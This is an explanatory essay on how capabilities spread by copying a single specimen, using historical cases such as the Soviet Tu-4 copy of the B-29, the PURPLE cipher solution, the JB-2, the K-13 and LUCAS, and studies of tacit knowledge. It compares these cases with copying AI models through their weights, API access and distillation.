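# How capabilities spread through copying, reverse engineering and distillation of a single obtained system

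## What one copy of a technology contains and what it lacks

Militaries and companies have long copied technologies from a single example. An air force recovers an enemy aircraft, or a company opens an account with a competitor's online service, and its engineers try to reach the same capability without repeating the years of work behind it. The one unit, file or point of access they obtain is the specimen. Reverse engineering means working out a product's design by examining a specimen, usually to reproduce it. In the 1940s, Soviet engineers reverse engineered the American B-29 bomber to build the Tu-4. The same practice now matters in artificial intelligence (AI). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, estimates that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the finished model is a set of computer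 files.

How much of a technology someone can reproduce from one copy depends on what that copy contains. Aircraft, programs and AI models differ considerably in what they contain, and an account on someone else's model differs from all three.

### Product, design, know-how and plant

The maker of a jet engine has four things that are easy to confuse: the working engine, the design, the know-how and process that turned the design into an engine, and the factory. The design consists of the drawings, dimensions and materials. The know-how includes tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and which neither the product nor its documents record. Someone who buys an engine receives only the first of the four.

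American officials needed these distinctions during the Cold War, when they had to decide which exports would help the Soviet Union most. For the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), written for the Pentagon, a task force of industry executives and officials studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and ranked 17 ways in which technology passes from one country to another. In every industry, it rated turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, as highly effective, and the sale of products without operating and maintenance data as low in effectiveness. The task force argued that "the detail of how to do things" mattered most, and judged that reverse engineering was "rarely an effective technique for discovering current design and manufacturing technology".

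A product embodies the know-how its maker had when designing it, and the maker has usually advanced beyond that by the time a copier takes the product apart. The most valuable know-how also varies by industry, lying in design and development for jet engines and in manufacturing for semiconductors.

These were the judgments of experienced people, unsupported by measurements, and the task force itself called its ranking arbitrary. Many of its members also came from companies that sold such products, and their advice would have freed most product sales from export control. They did concede that buying a product has one benefit for a copier, who can learn from it which approach worked and concentrate his resources there.

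### Why a design is easier to share than a factory

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and non-rival if it does not. This distinction separates what a copier must build again from what the copier can duplicate at will. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) uses a design as its standard example of a non-rival good. Once an engineer has drawn it, any number of factories can work from it at the same time, and another copy of the drawing costs almost nothing compared with the first. The factories are rival, and so are the workers, because a worker can be in only one place at a time.

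His illustration is a computer disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and turns out 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design. Write *A* for the non-rival inputs, *X* for the rival ones and *F* for output. Then

*F*(*A*, 2*X*) = 2*F*(*A*, *X*).

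A competitor that obtains *A* saves the 10,000 hours but still has to find all of *X*. This kind of copying removes a fixed cost but doesn't change the cost of production.

Non-rival goods can also be stolen without depriving their owners of their use. *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?* (Romer, 1990) cites cases from that year's newspapers. Two former Du Pont employees had demanded $10 million, threatening to reveal how the company made Lycra. Another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings and metallurgical formulas to make replacement blades for General Electric's turbines. General Electric claimed to have invested more than $200 million in the design. The drawings and formulas gave the firm information that it would have learned slowly, if at all, from a blade alone.

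Know-how that exists only as a person's skill can't be copied the way a drawing can. Romer gives the example of the ability to add, which costs as much to teach to a second person as to the first. Someone who obtains every document about a technology may still have to train their own people from scratch.

The owner of a non-rival good can use law, encryption or secrecy to try to keep it from others. Economists call a good excludable when such efforts work. Software and AI models are non-rival by nature, and they are excludable only as far as their owners' precautions work.

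### What an AI company has

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The model consists of the weights, which are the numbers that record those strengths; the architecture, which is the plan of how the units connect; and the code to run it. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

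Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a very large collection of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model with methods including supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it based on how well it does. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

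Inference means running the finished model to get answers. It also requires chips, though running a single copy takes far fewer than training did. During inference, many recent models generate intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer.

Most customers don't receive a model's weights. They send requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model that stays on its owner's computers, and receive text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes such a closed model as a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and processing before and after them. An API customer therefore observes the behaviour of the whole system and cannot be sure which part produced an answer.

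An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines the release as also including the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone who stole only the weights file might have to supply those pieces themselves. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that even a complete open-weight release can leave out the training data, the training code and the developer's procedures for filtering the data.

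The weights are enough for many purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, notes that whoever has the weights can reuse or modify the model, because they capture what it has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) held that full openness requires more than the weights, but that many of the risks of open release come from the weights alone.

The table shows what each kind of specimen provides. Programmers write a program as source code, which people can read, but customers usually receive a translation of it into instructions for the machine.

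| Specimen | Working product | Design | Know-how and process | Factory or computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aircraft | Yes: one, which wears out | In part, by measuring shapes and testing materials | Very little | None |
| One program | Yes, with as many copies as the copier likes | All the machine instructions; usually no source code | Very little | None, but an ordinary computer often suffices |
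| A model's weights, with architecture and code | Yes, with as many copies as the copier likes | Every number, without an explanation of what it does | None, unless the developer also releases data and training code | None; the copier needs his own chips for inference |
| An API account | Use of it, until the owner closes the account | None directly | None directly | The owner's, one request at a time |

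The last column shows the main difference between machines and software. Building another aircraft takes a factory, while copying a model's weights takes only a storage device. The copier doesn't need the maker's most expensive asset, the computing plant that trained the original.

### Three routes to a copy

Exact duplication lets someone reproduce a system without understanding it. It works for anything that consists of information, but not for an aircraft. A copied program or weights file performs just as the original does on suitable hardware.

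In reverse engineering, the copier opens the specimen, works out how its design functions and uses what he has learned to build a near-replica or a different product that does the same job.

A copier can imitate a system from its observed behaviour, without access to its internals. The copier records the system's inputs and outputs, then builds something that responds in the same way. Distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another, is an example, as is one of the best-documented feats of codebreaking in the Second World War.

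### Rebuilding a machine that nobody had seen

On 20 February 1939 the Japanese Foreign Office began to encipher its most secret diplomatic messages on a new machine, the Type B, which American codebreakers named PURPLE. The US Army's Signal Intelligence Service had solved its predecessor, RED, but could now read almost none of the traffic between Tokyo and the major embassies. According to *The Magic of Purple* (2021), published by the US signals-intelligence agency NSA, no westerner had ever seen a PURPLE machine. The codebreakers worked from radio intercepts. William Friedman, who supervised them, described their work in his *Preliminary Historical Report on the Solution of the "B" Machine*, dated 14 October 1940 and later declassified by NSA.

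PURPLE replaced each letter of a message with another and changed the pattern of replacement at every step. Like RED, it treated six letters of the alphabet separately from the other twenty. By April 1939 the team had found that the six ran through a fixed cycle of 25 substitutions, and could decipher them in almost any long message. From this partial text, an analyst might guess a phrase such as "the Japanese Government requests that". Some messages quoted documents that other parts of the US government had on file, which allowed the team to fill in up to 95 percent of the text. The team eventually had matching input and output for parts of about 15 long messages.

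The team still could not solve the twenty letters. Repetitions in the cipher text were rarer than chance would produce. The team estimated that it needed 20 to 25 messages sent on the same day with the same indicator, the group of digits that fixed the machine's starting position, but it never had more than two. So it devised a way to convert messages from different days to a common basis, which produced one crucial set of six from more than a thousand messages. The US Army historian Michael Bigelow recounts that Genevieve Grotjan, a 27-year-old statistician, found the pattern in them on 20 September 1940. A week later the team handed in its first two translations.

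Building the machine was the quicker part. In an electrical supply catalogue, an Army officer named Leo Rosen had come across a stepping switch, which telephone exchanges used to route calls. Friedman described the B-machine as 13 such switches with 25 positions each. One was for the six letters, and the other twelve were in three banks for the other twenty letters. The three banks gave 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 combinations. When Friedman signed his report, his staff were already deciphering messages on a hand-operated version they had designed. According to *Red and Purple*, an in-house NSA history, by 1 April 1941 the Americans could read 99 percent of the PURPLE traffic they intercepted.

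The codebreakers benefited from knowing the older machine, having the known texts, and hearing Japanese operators announce forthcoming changes over the air. The number of intercepted messages also mattered. According to the same history, an NSA class in 1982 tried to solve the Japanese systems with modern computers and five intercepted messages, and failed. The test was unfair because the five messages turned out to come from several different systems, but the instructor attributed the failure to having too few messages to show the properties that had once led to the solution.

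A copy can match a machine's behaviour without revealing how the original was built. The Americans had earlier built a copy of RED, a Japanese cipher machine, around a revolving commutator (a rotating electrical contact), and it deciphered RED messages. After solving PURPLE, Friedman concluded that the original RED had probably used telephone switches, but NSA's later history describes it as a commutator machine.

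An API customer can choose his own inputs, whereas Friedman's team had to wait for whatever Tokyo sent. But PURPLE had a compact mechanism, and the codebreakers could clearly tell when they had succeeded, because the right settings turned gibberish into Japanese. A language model accepts a practically endless range of prompts, and an imitation that matches it on a hundred thousand of them may still diverge on the next.

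### Where the copier's time goes

A copier's delay has four parts: obtaining the specimen, understanding it, reproducing it once, and producing it at scale. In the PURPLE case, understanding took nearly all the time. Interception began at once, finding the decisive pattern took 19 months, and a usable machine followed in under four weeks. Production at scale added little delay because a handful of machines were enough.

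With aircraft, far more of the work comes in the later stages. According to the Defense Science Board, even when the donor is willing to teach, the receiving country needs a definite goal with resources behind it, competent people who will do the work themselves, and industries able to supply parts, instruments and manufacturing equipment. A copier without a teacher presumably needs at least as much.

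Stolen weights may be very hard to obtain, but the copier can skip understanding how the model works and reproduce it by transferring a file. The scale at which he can run it then depends on how many chips he has for inference. An API account is normally easy to open, and most of the effort goes into reproduction, because the copier has to train his own model. Later sections measure these stages case by case. The stages can overlap, and the total effort for one copier may not apply to another who starts with better engineers or more computers.

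## Taking a machine apart and building it again

To copy the American B-29 bomber, Soviet engineers had to work through every stage of physical reverse engineering, from inspecting the aircraft to mass-producing the copy. The B-29 had pressurised crew compartments and remote-controlled guns aimed with analog computers. *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) puts the cost of the American B-29 programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project.

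The Soviet Union had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s, but during the war it concentrated on smaller aircraft. *Made in the U.S.S.R*, a Smithsonian Magazine history by the museum curator Von Hardesty, reports an estimate that the country had only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type. Moscow asked Washington for B-29s three times under the wartime aid programme, and Washington refused each time.

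### Three bombers and a wreck

On 29 July 1944 a B-29 named *Ramp Tramp* landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. *An American in Moscow*, published by Ingenium, Canada's national science museums, reports that two more followed in November, undamaged but low on fuel. A fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union interned the aircraft because it was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it. It later let the crews leave through Iran but kept the bombers.

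Soviet navy pilots first learned to fly the B-29. Semyon Reidel, a test pilot and engineer who knew English, studied the manuals found aboard, relabelled every switch in *Ramp Tramp* and took off in it on 9 January 1945. The navy's enthusiastic report on the aircraft strengthened Stalin's desire for a similar bomber. On 22 June 1945 the government ordered an exact copy, later called the Tu-4, and Stalin cancelled the long-range bomber that Andrei Tupolev's design bureau had begun that January. Tupolev, who had spent part of the previous decade as Stalin's prisoner, thought his own design was more promising but had to build the copy.

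Having three aircraft made the work easier because Tupolev's team did not have to choose between flying a bomber and taking it apart. They dismantled the *General H. H. Arnold Special*, left *Ding How* whole on the ground as a reference, and kept *Ramp Tramp* flying to gather data and train crews. They also took parts from the wreck.

### From parts to drawings

Tupolev first inspected the *Arnold Special* on the night of 10 July 1945. His team then took it apart, reversing the order in which Boeing and its subcontractors had put it together. They removed each large assembly, broke it down further, and measured, photographed, weighed, numbered and described every piece. They also marked where the wiring and hydraulic lines ran, because the separated parts would not show this.

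Measurements give a part's shape but not its material, so specialists analysed the composition of each part. Soviet plants then had to change their usual processes to produce equivalent materials. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially difficult because the American chemical industry that made them was more advanced than the Soviet one.

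A thousand draftsmen turned the results into drawings. CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, which covered the release of Hardesty's research, and Hardesty's own article both give about 105,000 parts and 40,000 detailed drawings. Some accounts give 105,000 drawings, but that figure seems to be the number of parts. The smaller figure is plausible, since one drawing can serve for every identical part. The team finished the design work in about a year.

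The difference between American and metric units affected the materials as well as the drawings. The B-29's aluminium skin had a standard thickness of 1/16 inch, or 1.5875 mm, and no Soviet plant could make sheet to that dimension. Using the next thicker metric sheet everywhere would have added weight and using the next thinner one would have reduced strength, so the engineers worked out how much strength each part needed and chose its thickness accordingly. The skin of the finished Tu-4 varied between 0.8 and 1.8 mm, and the aircraft weighed only about one percent more than a B-29.

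Smithsonian Magazine reports that Tupolev decided early on not to convert the American units, because it would take too long, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that his draftsmen converted them on every drawing. Either way, the sheet metal forced them to redesign part of an aircraft they had orders to duplicate.

### Nine hundred suppliers

Some 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes took part. Most belonged to ministries outside the aircraft industry, so Tupolev arranged for each ministry to appoint a senior official responsible for its parts. Anyone who delivered late or badly had to explain himself to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief. A dispatcher filled out four cards for every part on order, and two floors of the design bureau displayed the main components, each with its deadline and the name of the manager responsible.

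Stalin had a practical reason for demanding an exact copy. Changing one part forces changes to the parts around it, and each of those needs a decision. If every factory matched the Boeing sample, hundreds of them could work at the same time with little consultation. Tupolev could also cite the rule when suppliers lobbied for their own products.

People followed the rule out of fear, even where it had no engineering purpose. The team reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact interior paint scheme. Leonid Kerber, an engineer who worked with Tupolev on the project, told Hardesty in 1991 that copying such details protected them from accusations of disobeying Stalin.

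Elsewhere Tupolev obtained exceptions:

| Part of the B-29 | What the Tu-4 had |
|---|---|
| Remote-control system for the guns | A working copy, which surprised Western observers |
| .50-calibre machine guns | Soviet 23 mm cannon |
| Wright R-3350 engines, 2,200 horsepower | Soviet ASh-73TK engines, 2,300 horsepower |
| Large tyres | American tyres that Soviet agents bought as war surplus |
| Radar, wiring and hydraulic pressure | Modified versions |

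The engines would probably have taken the longest to copy, but the Soviet Union did not need to. Its factories had built Wright engines under licence for years, and the ASh-73TK was developed from that work.

### From the first aircraft to a fleet

By late summer 1946 the bureau had a full-scale mock-up. Plant No. 22 in Kazan installed the templates, jigs and machine tools for series production, and thousands of workers learned new skills while working 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. The first Tu-4 left the plant on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. A passenger version, the Tu-70, had already flown in November 1946 with parts from the dismantled B-29.

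Twenty aircraft went through state acceptance tests and had many faults. Engines overheated, propellers ran out of control, the de-icing failed and the landing gear stuck. CBS News quotes Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev Museum, joking that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones." The Soviet engine was a different model, so the fires more likely came from both countries pushing engines of related design to their limits than from a flaw the Soviets copied, which is how CBS explains them.

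The Tu-4 became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, and the Soviet Union built about 850. It could have reached Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission. On 18 October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test near Semipalatinsk.

The schedule depended heavily on conditions that few copiers have. Stalin gave the project priority across the country's industry, and the people working on it believed they could go to prison if they failed.

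### The American copy of the V-1

The US Army Air Forces copied a much simpler machine, the German V-1 flying bomb, in a few weeks. The V-1 was a small pilotless aeroplane with a one-ton warhead and a pulse jet, an engine that burns its fuel in rapid bursts. Germany first launched it against London on the night of 12 June 1944. On 9 July a cargo plane brought pieces of several unexploded but badly damaged V-1s to Wright Field in Ohio, according to *The JB-2 and the Dawn of the Sled Track*, a US Air Force history (Mailes, 2024).

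Engineers there had a copy of the engine running about three weeks later. Air & Space Forces Magazine says Ford finished it in 17 days. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* says 2,500 pounds of parts arrived on 13 July and a complete copy of the missile was ready within three weeks. That copy was probably built by hand at Wright Field, since the first missile from the manufacturer, Republic Aviation, came on 8 September.

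The Army had placed its contracts on 2 August, the day after General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Air Forces, asked for 1,000 missiles. Ford made the engines. Republic was responsible for the airframes but passed most of that work to the car maker Willys-Overland. Other companies supplied the controls, the launching rockets and the sleds. All these firms were already working in a large war industry, and none of the parts required a material or process new to them.

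The wreckage did not include a launcher, so the Americans designed their own. A V-1 has to be moving fast before its engine gives enough thrust to keep it in the air, and the Germans fired it up a ramp with a piston driven by steam from hydrogen peroxide. The Americans considered that chemical dangerous and used rockets instead. On 12 October 1944 the first American missile, the JB-2, left its ramp in Florida too slowly and came down in the sea after two miles. For the second test the engineers added a rocket, and the acceleration put the engine out. The launching system caused both failures. The fifth missile exploded on the ramp, and the sixth flew nine miles at 400 mph. Air University counts two successes in the first ten attempts and 128 in 164 by June 1945.

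The copy flew much like the original and was just as inaccurate. With German-style preset controls, it missed by an average of more than eight miles at a range of 127 miles. Radio control was no better at first, but after the war it reduced the average error to a quarter of a mile at 100 miles.

The Air Forces started work on an American-designed flying bomb, Northrop's JB-1, in the same month as the JB-2. It crashed 400 yards from the ramp on its first powered launch. Northrop then fitted it with the JB-2's pulse jet and renamed it the JB-10, but only two of ten flights were even partly successful. Each JB-10 cost about $55,425, against $8,620 for a JB-2. Air University blames Northrop for building a disposable weapon to aircraft standards. The JB-2's builders could see from the V-1 how crude a working flying bomb could be, while Northrop's engineers had to discover this for themselves.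 This is a single comparison, and Northrop had also chosen an unusual tailless shape that was hard to stabilise.

Producing the JB-2 in quantity was harder than copying it. In January 1945 Arnold ordered 75,000 more. Planners found that the programme would cost $1.5 billion and take a quarter of the Allied shipping for the European war. According to an earlier report, it would also cut bomb production by 17 percent. The War Department decided against mass production, and industry had delivered about 1,385 missiles when work stopped in September 1945.

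### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of its target. The War Zone's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait* dates its first production to 1955 and its first combat use to 1958, when Taiwan's air force fired it at Chinese fighters. In the usual story, told for example in MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets*, one hit a Chinese MiG-17 on 28 September 1958 but did not explode. The pilot flew home with the missile stuck in his aircraft, and Moscow pressed China to hand the missile over.

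According to The EurAsian Times, Soviet engineers copied the Sidewinder missile's heat-seeking, steering and stabilising mechanisms. Their version, the K-13, entered service in 1960 and became the main short-range missile of the Soviet and other Warsaw Pact air forces. This suggests it worked tolerably well, though test results would be stronger evidence.

According to Air & Space Magazine, however, the Soviets worked from stolen plans and copied the missile so faithfully that the K-13 shared its part numbers. The shared numbers don't prove that they had plans, because engineers could have read them from either drawings or markings on the parts. The team may have had both plans and a missile, in which case the K-13 is weaker evidence of how much engineers can learn from one specimen.

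The Soviet Union already had missile engineers, and the Sidewinder improved their training. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, who worked on the K-13, called the American missile "a university offering a course in missile construction technology", as quoted in Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024). Even so, when an improved Sidewinder entered service a few years later, the Soviets recruited a German architect named Manfred Ramminger to steal it.

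### The Shahed-136 and LUCAS

In the most recent of these cases, the United States copied a cheaper weapon from a less advanced country, reversing the usual direction. The weapon, Iran's Shahed-136, is a slow, noisy drone that flies a long distance and destroys itself on its target. Russia has launched thousands at Ukraine, and a Russian factory now makes up to 5,500 of its own version a month, according to FlightGlobal.

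Altman (2026), in *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon*, interviewed Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024 who had pushed for an American copy of the Shahed. Horowitz said that the United States obtained one from Ukraine in early 2024 and that the idea of copying it reached him that May. He remembered the cost as tens of millions of dollars. Nobody had objected, but the project had no budget, and the armed forces were used to buying small numbers of the best weapons available.

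SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, built the drone, called LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System). In *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, Parsch (2025) thinks it is most likely an armed version of the FLM 136, a Shahed lookalike that the company sells as a practice target for air defences. The Pentagon showed LUCAS to the public in July 2025. By December it had a squadron of the drones in the Middle East (Small Wars Journal, *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East*, 2025). American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran (DroneXL, 2026).

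LUCAS keeps the Shahed's general shape but isn't a replica. Some LUCAS drones carry a camera and a satellite link that lets an operator redirect them in flight. A Pentagon fact sheet from March 2026 gives a range of 434 nautical miles (804 km) and a cost of $10,000 to $55,000, and Air Data News reports a payload of about 40 pounds. Horowitz said later variants might match and then exceed the Shahed's range, which suggests that the first version falls short of it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in a statement reported by Sandboxx that the United States had taken the Iranian drones, "made them better, and fired them right back". He has also called LUCAS indispensable, but a commander's praise is weaker evidence than a published success rate. Horowitz considered such drones accurate but "pretty easy to shoot down".

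The manufacturer needed little from the traditional arms industry. Horowitz said that companies can build LUCAS with modified commercial manufacturing, which avoids many of the supply problems that affect larger missiles. The government also owns the design and could give it to several manufacturers at once.

### What the fast copies have in common

| Copy | Specimen | Time from specimen to first flight or public showing | Time from specimen to service |
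|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | Three bombers and a wreck | 34 months | Four to five years |
| JB-2 | Pieces of several flying bombs | 3 months | Never used in the war |
| K-13 | One unexploded missile, perhaps with stolen plans | Two years or less | About two years |
| LUCAS | A Shahed-136 from Ukraine | About a year and a half | About two years |

The three quickest copies are all weapons that fly once. Their engines and structures only have to last one trip, so a copier can accept materials and workmanship that would be dangerous in a bomber. The V-1 and the Shahed were also designed to be cheap, because Germany and Iran meant to build them in large numbers.

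Deciding to make a copy can take as long as making it. The Soviet Union held a B-29 for almost 11 months before Stalin ordered a copy, and the Pentagon needed time to find money for a drone that fitted none of its plans. But the general in charge of the JB-2 wanted the weapon before the wreckage had arrived.

Most of these copiers changed parts of the original design. The Americans launched the JB-2 with rockets and gave LUCAS a satellite link, and Tupolev used engines and guns that Soviet factories could already make. Such substitutions save time only if the copier has a suitable replacement.

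The copier's existing industry probably mattered most. American companies were already mass-producing the B-29 when they took on the far simpler V-1, and the Soviet Union had built American engines under license and had experience with large bombers. All four of these copies succeeded, so they alone can't show how a country with less industrial experience would have performed. The Sidewinder offers one comparison, because Moscow gave its design to China in return for help in acquiring the specimen. The Chinese version, the PL-2, did not officially enter service until 1967, seven years after the Soviet K-13, though politics may also have slowed the work.

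## Why a sample does not show how it was made

A copy can reproduce every visible feature of a specimen and still not work. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) describes a British group that built what was, as far as its members could see, an exact copy of a laser that ran in another laboratory. The copy didn't run, they couldn't explain why, and they gave up. Collins, a sociologist, was studying how physicists learned from one another to build this kind of laser, and he traced much of the physicists' trouble to tacit knowledge.

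### A laser nobody built from print

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser uses carbon dioxide at a higher pressure than earlier gas lasers could operate at. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret until announcing it in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

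In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser himself failed.

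The teachers often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a capacitor that had to sit close to the laser's top electrode, on a complicated metal frame. Anyone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put such a heavy part on the bench. The lead to the electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (tendency to resist a change in current) would stop the laser from working.

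Learners also wasted effort on details that didn't matter. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

Some of what the papers left out could have been written down. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian one told Collins that an article always contained enough to prove the result but never enough to let anyone else repeat it. A much fuller article came out later, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American university was building a laser from it, after telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. His study therefore can't fully separate what people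 could not write down from what they chose to leave out. He admitted that such a new field probably suited his argument unusually well, and he did not claim that it was impossible to build a working laser from published accounts alone.

A later case involved a much longer delay. Russian physicists had measured the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that Western laboratories first managed to repeat those measurements in the summer of 1999, about 20 years later, and he attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

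### Copying the bomb from its own plans

Better documents might have helped the laser builders. Nuclear weapons are a stricter test because two governments that tried to copy the first American plutonium bomb had detailed accounts of its design. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws on the history of the national programmes and designers' recollections. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* covers the same subject.

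Even the original designers underestimated the practical work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and many of its hardest problems had been in engineering.

The Soviet scientists who copied the American atomic bomb had its plans but not the people who had designed it. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, already had his own design in progress but decided that a copy would be safer. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially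 reduced the experimental work, since his staff had to do all the same calculations and experiments. The information did give them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

The British copiers also had help from more than 20 of their scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. These scientists had left their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. They could list the components and explain the principle, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. None of them knew how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode. The first plans for a British atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British bomb took five years and differed significantly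 from the American one.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 1967 |

MacKenzie, the source of these dates, accepts that the record rules out any statement of the form "it takes so many years to design a bomb". Every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the material had already been available. Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and some parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff.

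Some evidence counts against the view that this knowledge passes only through direct apprenticeship. The first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded. The Soviet Union, Britain and China also each moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in less than the seven years the United States had needed, and only France took longer.

By the late 1980s, nuclear weapon designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for predicting how a weapon would behave, yet they still considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 percent of it. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and that the United States had about 50 good designers. One had tried and failed to put everything he knew into a classified textbook. Many designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, which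 gave them a motive to stress judgment that only testing could develop. MacKenzie replies that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge.

From this, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If all the experienced designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft, even if it had the documents. The claim is plausible for the sophisticated American weapons of the 1980s but weaker for crude ones. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, says that nothing they found ruled out someone building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts.

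Dennis argues in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He cites reports that China gave Pakistan the blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, and judges that this hardly sped up the Pakistani programme.

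### What imitation costs in ordinary industry

Atomic bombs and experimental lasers are unusual products. In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first systematic measurements of the cost and time needed to imitate ordinary ones. They collected data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States, as Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. For each product, they compared the cost and time of legal imitation with the innovator's own. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of imitation.

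On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original and took about 70 percent as long. The cost ratio varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent. For about one product in seven, the imitator would save nothing, in many cases because the innovator had know-how that it had built up on related products and that no patent disclosed.

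An imitator can buy the finished product in a shop, and the ratio is still 65 percent partly because the researchers counted every cost up to the product's introduction. These costs include pilot plants, factory equipment and the start of marketing, which an imitator has to pay for whether or not he understands the design. In Paul Romer's terms, part of the figure is the price of rival inputs, so it is a weaker measure of how much thinking a copier has to do.

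A copier can learn most of what it needs from a sample of a drug. Mansfield writes that, without a patent, an imitator could often find out the composition of a new drug and begin making it quickly and at relatively low cost. Firms estimated that a patent added about 30 percent to the cost of imitating a drug, compared with about 7 percent for electronics and machinery. Electronics and machinery firms presumably needed patents less because their products were already harder to copy.

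### Soviet chips and computers

Semiconductors are among the harder products to reproduce from a sample. An engineer can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph its circuits under a microscope. But the photographs don't show the furnace temperatures, the gas mixtures or the purity of the chemicals used to make it, and small errors in any of these can ruin most of a batch.

Soviet industry nevertheless made copying its policy. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) describes how the minister in charge of electronics gave an engineer an American integrated circuit in the 1960s and ordered an exact copy within three months. Soviet factories produced working copies, and by the late 1970s they had a version of Intel's 8080 processor, released in 1974. They had much more trouble making chips in large numbers to a consistent standard. Miller contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where copying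 worked well for the Soviet Union because a country needs a limited number of warheads. Chip companies had to make millions of cheap, reliable parts, and the American ones improved their processes so quickly that a perfect copy was out of date by the time it reached production.

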